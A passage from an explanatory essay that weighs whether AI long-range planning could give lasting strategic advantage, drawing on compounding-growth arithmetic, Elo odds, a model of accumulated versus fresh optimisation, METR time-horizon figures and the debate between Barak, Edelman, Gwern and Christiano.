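| 50 | Factor of 1.42 | 84% |
| 100 | Factor of 1.65 | 92% |

Forecasts of either economy get steadily worse over longer horizons, as Barak and Edelman say, but the lead becomes more reliable because the yearly advantage adds up faster than the shocks do. A power can therefore gain from planning a century ahead even if it cannot predict what the world will look like along the way. Poor long-range forecasts, such as those Tetlock and colleagues measured, are good evidence about prediction but much weaker evidence about whether one planner can beat another.

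The example assumes that the advantage lasts a hundred years and that the rival never catches up. Barak's reply is strongest against these assumptions. If most of the extra growth comes from simple policies, such as investing more and staying out of ruinous wars, people can follow them as well as any machine. Long-range planning by AI would give a lasting lead only if some of that growth came from decisions that its rivals couldn't make or copy.

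### Small advantages over a rival

The better planner tends to win a contest, even if both plans are far from the best. Gwern uses chess, where neither humans nor programs come close to searching the whole game, to show how much a small difference can matter. At his peak, Magnus Carlsen had an Elo rating of about 2882, and the leading program of 2016 had about 3358. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in one game. If the games are independent and none is drawn, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

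Repetition can also magnify a much smaller advantage, but it takes more contests. A side that wins 52 per cent of single contests would win a series of 101 about 66 per cent of the time and a series of 1,001 about 90 per cent of the time. Investors and shipping companies make thousands of similar decisions, and Gwern is surely right that a 1 per cent advantage is worth a great deal to them. A government that declares war once cannot build up an advantage in that decision through repetition. It could do so in the thousands of smaller decisions it makes about repairs, supplies and individual attacks, but a bad decision to fight could cancel all the gains.

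AI systems might therefore change the balance of power between states first through logistics and engineering, where people can check results quickly. Barak and Edelman would accept this. They disagree with Gwern about whether similar advantages exist in top-level decisions, which are few and take years to show results.

### Pooling direct optimisation

L Rudolf L takes an intermediate position in the second of his essays on wisdom. He compares the direct optimisation going on in the world with the stock of results that earlier optimisation has left behind. Let D(t) be the amount of direct optimisation at time t, and let the stock A(t) be the sum of all past efforts, each weighted by how relevant it still is. If D grows at a steady rate g and old results lose relevance at a rate k, his model gives

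A/D = 1/(g + k)

With growth of 2 per cent a year and a loss of relevance of 3 per cent, the stock of accumulated knowledge is worth 20 years of current effort. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the stock would fall to about three years' worth and stay there. Fresh thinking would matter more than it does now, but accumulated knowledge would never become irrelevant. This conclusion assumes that growth settles at a steady rate. If the rate kept rising without limit, the ratio of the stock to current effort would fall towards zero, and he accepts that the model is less useful just after a very sudden takeoff.

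He then asks who does the direct optimisation. He argues that new ideas tend to come from individuals and small groups, even though large organisations have more minds. People can pass only a little of what they know to one another, so a hundred people don't add up to one mind with a hundred times the power. AI systems may not have this problem, in which case a company with a huge number of chips could out-think the start-ups that now out-think it.

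This is a plausible guess about organisations, but pooling would do less for the search itself. With ten options at each step, a thousand copies of a program searching one tree together would search only three steps deeper than one copy. Pooling would help more with a plan that divides into parts. One copy could work on the railways and another on ammunition, and each could give the others its full reasoning instead of a two-page summary. That would help them find out early that the troop trains in the earlier example can't arrive in time.

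Pooling also gives less of a lead if others can copy the results. L Rudolf L's example is the central bank, which many countries adopted after seeing it work elsewhere, without repeating the reasoning behind it. He expects AI systems to keep drawing on human knowledge and to produce results that people can mostly follow. He also considers that their work might resemble AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which people can analyse but struggle to fully understand. Rivals would find such results much harder to copy.

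### What current systems can do

The best-known measurements of how AI performance changes with task length come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks. METR first times skilled people on each task. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds on four out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

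| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and concluded that it needed to add much longer ones. Estimates of very long horizons are therefore partly extrapolation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is more than five times the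 central estimate.

If a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. In the table it is between a fifth and a tenth, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. These models must fail at some fairly short tasks while completing some much longer ones. The horizon is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't measure how many steps ahead a model can plan.

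Puzzles let researchers lengthen a plan while keeping the rules the same. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of several reasoning models, now well over a year old, collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi as the number of discs grew. Critics answered that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits, and that a model could write a short program to produce all the moves. As the dispute illustrates, the final score on such tests doesn't distinguish a model that can't find a plan from one that makes a slip in writing out a thousand moves.

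### Long tasks and long plans

Nearly every task METR measures is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, even if it takes a person a week, because somebody can run the software and see whether it works. Their essay predicted that AI would have great success at this kind of work, so rising time horizons don't contradict it.

When another reader asked whether they expected AI systems in 2026 to be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods, Barak made the narrower forecast that such systems would be made up of pieces that each make progress people can understand. A self-driving car might cross the United States, but it would do so in a series of short drives. Its developers wouldn't train it by rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles.

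Training on distant rewards is difficult because success becomes rarer with each added step, as Barak and Edelman explain in the essay. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.5 per cent of attempts get through 50 steps, and about one in 38,000 gets through 100. A program that learns only from the final result would almost never see a success. AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because chess and Go allow few moves and a program can return to any position to try a different move.

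Christiano agreed that this would hold AI systems back, but he thought it mattered less than it seems. He saw most long-range planning as short pieces of thinking about the distant future, such as drawing an inference or revising a draft plan, so a system could learn these skills on quick tasks and then use them on slow ones. He was less sure about understanding a new subject deeply or forming new concepts, which may take a long time to learn and test. If he is right, progress on software is some evidence of progress on strategy, but does not measure it.

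In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda argues that even passing the current coding benchmarks wouldn't be a good measure of planning and strategic ability. One possible reason is that a programmer can run the tests after every change, undo a mistake, and try again in an identical copy of the system, while a general can do none of these once the troops have crossed the border. Another is that software usually divides into parts with clear boundaries, which is when subgoals save the most search.

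The largest difference between programming and strategy is the opponent. A compiler applies the same rules on every attempt, but a rival government studies its opponent's habits and can exploit them, as the program that beat KataGo did. A plan that succeeds 80 per cent of the time against a fixed problem may fail almost every time against someone who has learned to expect it.

Barak and Edelman asked for experiments on how noise and unpredictability affect trained programs of different sizes. Adding opponents who adapt would test the disputed claim more directly. Researchers could match stronger planners against weaker ones in games of increasing length and randomness, giving both sides the same tools for short tasks. If the stronger planners' lead shrank towards zero as the games got longer, that would support Barak and Edelman. A lead that held steady or grew would support Gwern and Kosoy,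 at least for worlds as simple as the game.
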